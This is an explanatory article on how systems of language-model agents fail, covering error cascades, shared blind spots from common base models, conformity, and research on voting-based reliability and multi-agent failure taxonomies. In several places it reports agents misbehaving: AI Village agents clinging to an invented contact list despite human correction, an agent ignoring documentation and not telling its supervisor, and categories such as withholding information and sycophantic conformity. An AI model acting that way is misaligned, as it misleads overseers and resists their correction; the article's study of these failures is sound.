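# Cascading errors, shared blind spots and conformity in systems of language-model agents

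## What multi-agent systems are and three ways they fail

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages or combine their outputs on a task. Many of today's agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers add software that lets it use tools (a web browser, a database, a booking system), keep a memory of earlier steps and take actions towards a goal. The underlying trained model is called the agent's base model, and any number of agents can run on the same one.

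Much of the vocabulary for how such systems go wrong comes from Australia's Gradient Institute. Its paper *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it generates a plan, acts, observes the result and starts again. The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of several calls to a language model in advance. An agent can handle more variety than a workflow but is less predictable. Words like "plan" are shorthand in this field for software output that would count as planning if a person produced it.

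### Why organisations connect agents

Organisations adopt agents mainly to save labour. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners in the second half of 2025 and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of those who gave reasons for building agents, 80% named higher productivity, 72% fewer hours of human work, and only 12% reducing risk. Respondents had the most difficulty with reliability.

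Companies often move from one agent to several because departments automate their work separately, but some tasks involve more than one department. When a company hires someone, for example, an HR agent has to get an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll. Reid and colleagues expect companies to find it quicker to let those agents communicate directly. Agents also work together within a single department, where one customer-service agent might sort incoming queries and pass the technical ones to another.

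Developers also split jobs among agents because a language model's performance can degrade as its context, the text it works from, gets longer. Each agent gets a shorter and more relevant context, and the agents can work at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a setting that lets a main agent automatically delegate independent parts of a task to subagents and combine their results. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a lead agent that investigates a software fault while its subagents go through the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets.

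It is harder to establish how many organisations run such systems. In a follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, a system with several agents often ran only one at a time, with each agent handing the whole case to the next. Agents that nobody meant to connect could still interact through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

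### Four settings

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four settings, which differ in topology (which agents receive messages from which others), in whether the agents share one goal, and in how long each agent persists.

The simplest system is a single agent that carries out a whole task, such as an assistant that sorts email and drafts replies. It belongs on the list because its faults carry over to every larger system.

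In the next setting, a central agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called delegates, and combines their results. A research pipeline might work this way, with separate delegates for searching the literature, summarising it and writing code. The delegates generally do not see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides the work badly, they have little information that would reveal the mistake.

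A collaborative swarm has no central agent. Its agents, which often have different specialisms, work on a shared problem and discuss it frequently with one another. A company might use a swarm to diagnose a major infrastructure breakdown, with each agent examining the fault from a different technical angle.

A distributed task force is closer to a set of departments. Each agent has its own standing job (personnel, finance, IT support), keeps its memory over time, and contacts the others only when their work overlaps. An agent may not know in advance which other agents exist. Its goal fits its own department and can conflict with what the organisation as a whole needs.

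Real deployments mix these types, and the classification is useful mainly for showing where to look for failures. Reid and colleagues treat spreading errors as a concern in all four settings, including the single agent, which can build on its own earlier mistake. Failures that come from similar models, or from agents deferring to one another, require at least two agents. Reid and colleagues rate the risk from deference as lower under an orchestrator than in a swarm or a task force. This fits the topology, because delegates report to the orchestrator and need not see one another's answers.

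The 2025 report deliberately covers only systems in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It leaves out rival companies' agents, open markets and hostile outsiders. It also focuses on agents that fail because they are unreliable, and contains much less about agents that deceive. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) commissioned the report to understand emerging risks from AI, and published the 2026 follow-up as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The follow-up also covers agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority.

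A system can easily extend beyond one organisation without anyone noticing. As Reid and colleagues point out in the 2026 report, a help desk designed for human customers becomes part of a larger system as soon as a customer sends an agent to ask a question. These larger systems have the same failures as systems inside one organisation, as well as others.

### Cascades

A cascade is the spread of an error through agents that build on one another's outputs. The first wrong statement or action is called the seed error. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues illustrates a cascade with an invented manufacturer that uses four agents to manage its supply chain.

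The forecasting agent predicts demand well, but it misreads a bar chart in a fourth-quarter sales report and takes "10.5K units" of a key product as "105K units". The procurement agent places rush orders, at premium prices, for the materials to make 105,000 units. The production agent now has a large forecast and a large delivery on its way, which appear consistent, so it rearranges the factory schedule, moves workers off other product lines and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space across three states. By the time human managers notice, the company has committed millions.

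Three of the four agents in this story did their jobs correctly on the figures they had. The false number stayed ten times too large from the first step to the last, but the money and capacity committed because of it grew. "Error amplification" can refer to growth in an error's size or in its reach and effects, and we can't infer one from a measurement of the other.

The procurement order also made the forecast look better supported than it was. The production agent received two signals that agreed, but both came from the same misread chart.

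A cascade requires one agent to use another's output as its input and to take that input as given. Reid and colleagues think language-model agents are prone to take input as given. OpenAI advises developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent and to delegate work that has a clear question and an expected result. This advice would not have protected this manufacturer, whose main steps all depend on one another, because ordering, production and shipping have to follow from the forecast.

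### Monoculture collapse

Monoculture collapse is the simultaneous failure of several agents because they run on the same or similar models. Even agents that have no contact with each other will tend to fail on the same input if the weakness lies in the base model they share. The general term for this is correlated errors, which are mistakes that different agents or models make on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

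Reid and colleagues imagine a bank that detects fraud with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that this model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree, and the fraud goes unnoticed until human auditors spot the pattern.

This failure is hard to see because the agents agree. An organisation that runs five checks would ordinarily take five matching results as strong evidence, but here they provide closer to one check's worth. Using different base models helps only to the extent that the models differ. Many have the same basic architecture, overlapping training text and similar training methods, so switching suppliers may leave part of the weakness in place.

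Sharing one model also simplifies maintenance and makes behaviour more predictable. Pan and colleagues had data on this for only 22 systems, of which 41% ran on a single model. The teams they interviewed that used several models did so to save money on simple subtasks, to handle speech or specialist material, or to keep an old model running because a new one would break the system. Protection against shared mistakes was not among their reasons, so a system with several models may have some protection, but by accident.

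### Conformity

Conformity occurs when an agent abandons its own answer for the one its peers give. It requires agents to see each other's answers, as they do in a discussion or in a vote where each agent can read earlier votes. One likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be agreeable at the expense of accuracy. Each agent that switches to the majority's answer makes the majority larger, which increases the pressure on those that still disagree.

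Reid and colleagues give the example of a consulting firm's panel of agents planning a product launch. One agent pushes early for an aggressive social-media campaign, the others go along with it, and the plan ends up leaving out trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the market better. This case is less clear-cut than the misread chart because a marketing plan has no correct answer to check against at the time. They consider the danger greatest in such cases, where agents have no established facts to test a claim against.

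### Telling the three apart

Suppose five agents review the same invoice and all wrongly approve it. If none of them saw the others' output, the cause cannot be a cascade or conformity, but it could be monoculture collapse. If they ran on five very different models but discussed the invoice first, conformity is the more likely cause. If four of them relied on a total that the fifth had calculated, the failure is a cascade.

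Cascades and conformity both spread through the links between agents, so they are the easiest pair to confuse. They differ in whether the receiving agent already had its own answer when the message arrived. In a cascade it usually didn't. The procurement agent, for example, had never read the sales chart, so it had no forecast of its own to compare with the one it received. An agent that conforms has already reached an answer, perhaps the right one, and drops it after receiving the message.

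The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Hiding the agents' first answers from one another gives them less opportunity to conform, but doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. Mixing base models reduces the shared blind spot, but a procurement agent running on a different company's model could still act on an earlier agent's error and order materials for 105,000 units.

Reid and colleagues list three further failure modes. Agents may misread or lose messages, fail to account for what other agents know or intend, or pursue separate goals that produce a poor result for the whole organisation.

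### How they combine

These failures usually occur together. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues no longer treat similar models and conformity as failures. They class both as risk factors, conditions that make a failure more likely, and connect both to two outcomes. The first is false consensus, stable agreement among agents on a wrong claim. Agents can reach it because they share a weakness from the start or because they persuade one another, and the final unanimous answer looks the same either way. The second is the cascade, which a monoculture makes more likely because a receiving agent with the sender's blind spot is less likely to catch the sender's mistake.

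One real example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's model o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and the Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. All four then spent four days trying to recover the contents, while people repeatedly told them that there had never been any.

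*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, by AI Digest, attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement. Reid and colleagues give a larger role to the file, which every agent that found it treated as proof that the list was real. Their account seems to fit the early stage better, because the other agents had no earlier, correct answer to abandon, which makes that stage a cascade. The later stage, in which the agents stuck to the story despite human correction, is harder to classify. A monoculture in the narrow sense did not cause the spread, because the group included models from different companies.

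### The dispute

None of this shows that several agents do worse than one. In *Multiagent orchestration*, Anthropic tells developers that running agents in parallel, each with its own isolated context, helps improve output quality. Anthropic sells the product, but the reasoning has a long history outside AI companies. Separate attempts at a problem tend to go wrong in different places, so comparing them exposes the mistakes. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge, in a footnote to the 2025 report, that agents can correct individual errors by voting or averaging their outputs.

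Their main claim, however, is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", because interaction creates failures that no test of a single agent would reveal. Both sides can accept that each extra agent may catch an error or spread one. They disagree about whether adding agents makes a system more or less reliable overall, which depends on how often agents make the same mistakes and whether a connected agent is more likely to correct a wrong answer or adopt it.

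## The case that more agents make a system more reliable

People who favour adding agents draw on an old engineering idea that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. Computer memory and communication lines flip or lose bits all the time, but error correction repairs the damage, so we can treat them as exact. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, propose the same approach for language models. Developers would accept that any single answer may be wrong and run enough agents for the correct answers to outvote the wrong ones.

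### Voting

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who published a theorem about juries in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The voters' errors are independent, meaning one voter's mistake gives no information about whether another will make one. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

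Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. If each voter is right with probability p, the new pair will correct a group that is wrong by one vote with probability p², and overturn a group that is right by one vote with probability (1 − p)². Groups that are right by one vote outnumber those that are wrong by one vote in the ratio p to 1 − p, so corrections occur in proportion to p²(1 − p) and reversals of correct results in proportion to p(1 − p)². Corrections are more common whenever p is above one half, so each extra pair makes the group more likely to be right. In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is then a majority.

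Suppose five agents check an invoice and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%, because there are ten ways to choose the three. The probability is 0.64% for exactly four and 0.03% for all five. The majority is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. With three agents, the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time, and with eleven, 1.2%. But if each agent is wrong 60% of the time, taking the majority of five raises the error rate to 68%.

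Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this idea on language models in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024). They put each question to a model up to 40 times and took the most common answer. Most of their "agents" were repeated queries, with no tools or memory. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 went from 35% correct to 59%, which beat a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version (54%). GPT-3.5 went from 73% to 85%, close to the 88% that GPT-4 scored with one answer. Gains on a chess task were much smaller, between one and four percentage points.

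The smaller Llama model could gain from voting even though it was right only 35% of the time, because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If the wrong votes scatter among them, the right answer can win with well under half the votes. With only two options, Condorcet's theorem implies that voting would make such a model worse. The model still failed on 41% of the problems after 40 attempts, presumably because its most common answer to those problems was wrong, which more votes would not have changed. Li and colleagues also found that the gain from voting rose and then fell as they made an arithmetic task harder.

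Voting has also worked for agents that use tools. *Aviary* (2024) reported gains of about 20 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, after leaving out the attempts in which an agent failed or was unsure.

### Long tasks

A vote on the final answer helps less when the work has many steps, because almost every attempt may contain a mistake somewhere. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the product of the chances for each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps correctly, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

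Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this rule to show that the chance of completing a task falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue for better models, but the arithmetic is the same if the extra accuracy comes from a vote.

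The product rule assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, told it which word to look up at each turn, and asked it to keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more.

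This result is a reason to give each step to a fresh agent that never sees the earlier errors. The reason is weaker for newer models, since Sinha and colleagues found no such effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They also found that combining several parallel answers did not match the gains from a larger model.

Voting can only remove mistakes that don't keep recurring, so it matters whether errors on long tasks are random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on several long tasks fit a gradual build-up of small random errors better than a collapse of reasoning. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), however, argues that a falling success rate on longer tasks is not enough to identify the cause.

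### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues applied voting to every step of a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added.

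Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate agent. Each agent receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next agent. These agents are very limited, closer to single model calls than to the agents companies use for customer service or coding.

Several agents attempt each move independently. An answer wins once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case because all the wrong votes then count together. The correct answer wins with probability

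pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

We can derive this by pairing up possible sequences of votes. Each sequence in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is pᵏ/(1 − p)ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the right answer is also pᵏ/(1 − p)ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one.

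The chance of completing the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the results for one million steps and agents that are right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 2.0 |
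| 3 | about 1 in 1 million | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 1 in 100 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 costs about a third more and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so at this accuracy a task a thousand times longer needs a lead just one or two votes larger.

The saving depends on voting at every step. If each agent made 1,000 moves before a vote, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be free of mistakes, so the system would need an enormous number of attempts to get correct ones that matched. Meyerson and colleagues therefore split the task as finely as possible.

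The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that made roughly one error per thousand moves. At that rate, k = 3 was enough to meet the target of a 95% chance of success, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format, then queries the model again. Long answers were suspect because they often contained muddled, repetitive reasoning. Past about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong.

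Such long answers were rare, so discarding them changed the average error rate very little, but it did more to reduce repeated errors on the same move. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted long or badly formatted answers, and fewer when they rejected them. This problem had not appeared in an earlier trial, when they ran 10,000 random moves twice and no move failed both times. One move in the full run needed 18 votes before the correct answer pulled ahead, because several agents mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

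An obvious objection is that a short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a million calls to a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan over a great many steps. The result is strong evidence on that narrower point, but much weaker evidence about office work, where nobody supplies a perfect strategy in advance.

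### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to business tasks such as reconciling invoices, routing customer complaints and finding liability clauses in contracts. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

A planning module first breaks the task into small actions and records which ones depend on others. Five agents then attempt each action, using small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Software groups answers that have similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the winning group, and the system passes that answer to the actions that depend on it.

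In one example, the system checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract by splitting the job into eight actions. All five agents agreed on each of the first six. On the seventh, one agent added a column incorrectly and the others outvoted it. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

Patel and colleagues' main claim is that agents with a 5% error rate reach 0.11% when five of them vote, and 3.4 defects per million when the system can call on 13. These figures are best read as calculations, although they are presented as experimental results. Patel and colleagues derive the defect rates in an appendix from the same formula as the invoice calculation above, and they do not report how many tasks they ran or how many errors they saw.

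For 13 independent agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4, which is the manufacturing threshold. The system also doesn't use 13 agents for every action. As the algorithm is written, three matching answers out of five settle an action, so three agents with the same wrong answer would never trigger a larger vote.

When Patel and colleagues ran the system, they report, it took about 47% longer than a single agent, and votes were contested on about 11% of actions. Their example of a contested vote is a three-to-two split, which five independent agents with a 5% error rate would produce only about 2% of the time. The difference suggests that the real tasks were harder or more ambiguous than the calculation assumes. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different companies. With that figure, their formula for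 correlated errors guarantees only that defects stay below about 4,000 per million. The design may well be useful, but the paper doesn't show that it meets the standard it is named after.

### Specialists and checkers

The case for several agents rests on dividing work as well as repeating it. Giving each agent a different job keeps its context short and lets developers test or replace it without changing the others. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that this division improves safety, because an agent that handles one small step needs little access to anything else, which makes it easier to contain and audit.

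Li and colleagues give early evidence that dividing the work helps. They asked models to place the result of a calculation in one of 32 ranges. GPT-4 alone was right 35% of the time. When GPT-3.5 first narrowed the result to one of eight broader ranges and GPT-4 then chose within it, accuracy rose to 47%. But GPT-3.5 also improved, from 21% to 31%, when it handled both stages, so much of the benefit probably came from splitting the problem rather than from combining two models.

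Another option is to have one agent do the work and a separate agent check it. If the first agent makes a mistake on 5% of tasks and the checker catches four out of five mistakes, mistakes remain on 1% of tasks. A checker can help even when it couldn't have done the work itself, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding one. It can also work without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so that faulty reasoning doesn't mislead it. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes Multi-Agent Verification, a method by Lifshitz and colleagues that combines several checkers to choose better outputs from a language model. This differs from multi-agent debate, in which agents read one another's answers and argue about them.

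A checker can be ordinary code instead of a language model. In MAKER, a few lines of code reject any position that does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. Such code can't share a language model's blind spots, but it can only test rules that a programmer can write down.

### What the case assumes

All the calculations above hold only if errors are mostly independent. Agents that share a base model may not meet this condition, even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about human voters, who can all be misled by the same evidence.

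In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show that voting can fail badly when errors repeat. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces have to swap sides, and made a fresh model call for each move, as MAKER does. With 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, voting on each move raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 13 pieces a side, voting never succeeded, although the puzzle takes only 195 moves, compared with the million that MAKER completed.

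The cause was a small number of hard moves on which o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. On such moves, extra votes make the correct answer less likely to win. If an agent is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the correct answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10. A high average accuracy can hide this problem, since getting one such move wrong is enough to ruin the whole task.

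Pushkin and Abbé raised success on the larger puzzle to 76% by having o4-mini predict eight moves ahead when votes disagreed, and then combining predictions made from neighbouring positions. This suggests that the smallest steps are not always best, because an agent sometimes needs a little context to notice a mistake. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group might do better, although they did not test one.

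The case also needs steps whose results someone can compare or check. This is simple in the Towers of Hanoi, where two agents either give the same move or they don't. On o4-mini's hardest Checkers Jumping moves, the usual mistake was to leave one piece out of a long row, which a program that counted the pieces would have caught. There is no such test for how urgent a complaint is. Grouping written answers by meaning, as Patel and colleagues do, makes it possible to vote on them, but it may group two answers that differ only in one important digit. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of a general principle, that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero. Its mathematics covers checks with a definite result, such as a test that passes or fails, but not messages that are persuasive and wrong.

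Finally, the division of the task has to be correct, and agents have to follow it. *One Step at a Time* (2026) distinguishes between a plan that a model is free to depart from and one that outside software enforces. MAKER uses an enforced plan written by people. In a small experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents do the planning instead, with some proposing ways to split the problem and others voting on the proposals. The system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication divides into parts much more neatly than most work does. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on long business tasks and found that they could carry out individual steps successfully and still deliver a result that failed the final checks.

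Voting on a step can't correct a mistake in that step's input. In the earlier example of the misread sales chart, several agents reading the chart independently might have caught the error, but five procurement agents working from the wrong forecast would have voted unanimously for the wrong order.

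## The case that connecting agents creates new failures

Those five procurement agents could each pass any test of turning a forecast into an order and still order far too much. People who distrust connected agents argue from cases like this that an organisation can test and improve each agent separately and still miss the failures that arise from the messages between them.

### The argument from interaction

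Reid and colleagues start from the odd ways language models fail. A person who is good at physics can usually do mathematics, but a model may solve expert coding problems and then fail to make a basic web page. Its performance can also change sharply when someone rephrases a request, spells a word differently or slightly alters an image. Over a long interaction, an agent may lose track of its earlier instructions or its role. Models also pick each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

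Voting among copies of a model would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a gap in abilities that every copy shares. Such gaps are also hard to predict. A manager who sees an agent summarise market trends expertly has little reason to suspect that it can't read a bar chart.

A human buyer would probably question an order ten times the usual size. Reid and colleagues expect an agent to accept the figure, partly because it sees only a fraction of the whole task and has no good way to judge how competent the sender is. Most of their argument rests on this expectation, but they illustrate it with invented examples and don't measure how often it happens. If agents questioned implausible inputs often enough, a chain of them would catch mistakes that one agent would miss.

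A single agent doing all four jobs in the supply chain might have misread the same chart, but it would still have had the chart in its context when it scheduled the factory, and could have looked again. Because the work was split, the production agent had only the forecast and the delivery, not the chart that would have exposed the mistake.

Some of Reid and colleagues' examples involve no factual error. In one, during a power cut, an agent that manages the electricity grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, though it can't yet carry a full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. They all switch on their appliances, which causes a worse blackout.

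In another example, a forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent places huge orders based on current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the stock arrives. Either decision would have been reasonable on its own, so testing either agent alone would have found no fault.

Testing every combination of agents' responses is impractical. Five agents that can each respond to a situation in ten ways have 100,000 possible combinations. Agents also adapt to one another, and updating one agent's model can cause failures in a system that used to work.

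Any one of these examples is enough to show that safe agents can make an unsafe system. They don't show how often this happens, or whether the harm outweighs the benefit of having extra agents to catch errors.

### Networks and shared models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares groups of agents to power grids and financial markets, where a small local fault can bring down a large system. Much of the report concerns agents with conflicting goals, but its analysis of networks also applies to agents that share a goal. Networks of AI agents may be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, because software is easy to copy and one agent can interact with many kinds of partner.

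They also ran a small experiment on how well information survives repeated rewriting. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

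This is a loss of roughly 6% of the surviving answers at each rewrite, which might look acceptable in a test of one rewrite. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking it for a funny version encourages it to drop details. A missing fact is also different from a false one, so the experiment is better evidence that repeated rewriting loses information than that it makes errors grow. The same loss could do more harm when an orchestrator passes on instructions, because a delegate might then competently carry out the wrong task.

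Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of base models, since few organisations can afford to train a leading one. Developers may also train new models on text from older ones, which could make models more alike. The resulting monoculture could extend across many companies, so that businesses that have never dealt with one another could suffer from the same flaw at the same time.

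### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

The evidence so far consists mostly of scenarios, but *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of real runs. It collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of the agents' messages and actions, from seven frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office-style questions. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the frameworks faced different tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

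The researchers built their list of failures from 150 of the traces. Experts read them without a fixed set of categories, described what went wrong and grouped the descriptions. Annotators then labelled traces separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

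A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. A language model labelled the larger collection, and its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of recorded failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
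| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | about 24% | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The other five types, which each account for less than 3%, are disobeying an assigned role, losing the conversation history, restarting a conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. An earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, put the three groups at about 42%, 37% and 21%. Those figures still appear in papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

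One trace shows how two types of failure can combine. A supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login required a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor. The login failed, and the supervisor never asked why.

The study supports the argument from interaction less than its title suggests. Only about 10% of the failures were cases of an agent not asking for clarification, withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. Other failures, such as repeating steps, failing to stop or contradicting its own reasoning, can also happen to a single agent. Without a matching breakdown for single agents, we can't tell how many of the failures came from connecting agents.

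The list also has no category for errors that spread between agents. *MAADBench* (2026) added one, along with a category for agents that lack the ability to do their part. The 14 types therefore describe how a run went wrong but not how often one agent's mistake caused the next.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix two of the frameworks, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. ChatDev originally produced a correct program on 25.0% of tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this rate to 34.4%. In a separate change, the agents had to keep revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had addressed every review comment, and the rate rose to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the best result may amount to five extra programs.

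On school mathematics problems, better prompts helped the other framework, AG2, but a new arrangement made little difference when the agents ran on GPT-4.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that individual fixes are not enough, and conjecture that better base models won't be either, because the organisation of the agents is itself at fault. Their data can't settle this, because they come only from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, is almost two years old and GPT-4 is almost four, so the failure rates are best read as results for older models.

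Some of the same failures have appeared in later models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to runs on three of these models and found that wrong checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult a stronger model, the main failures were wrong checking and ignoring the other agent's input. Consulting gave agents new opportunities to ignore input, especially on software tasks.

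The list of 14 failure types now looks incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gathered failures that developers had recorded on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart on the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in Cemri and colleagues' systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that keep private information from one another fail in other ways, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

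### The case for a single agent

Some developers draw a stronger conclusion, that one capable agent is usually the better design. Yan (2025) argued this in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Suppose an orchestrator has to build a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

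Sending both agents the original request would help only a little. In practice, the request may have come out of a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have read files or run tools before it divided the job. Details from any of these steps could affect what the request means. Yan therefore recommends sharing an agent's full history, not just individual messages.

Even with a full history, agents working at the same time can't see what the others decide about details nobody specified, such as the visual style. The simplest solution is to have a single agent work through the steps in order, so that each decision can take account of the earlier ones.

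Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M a message that some agent writes from C. The message depends on the answer only through the context, so a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

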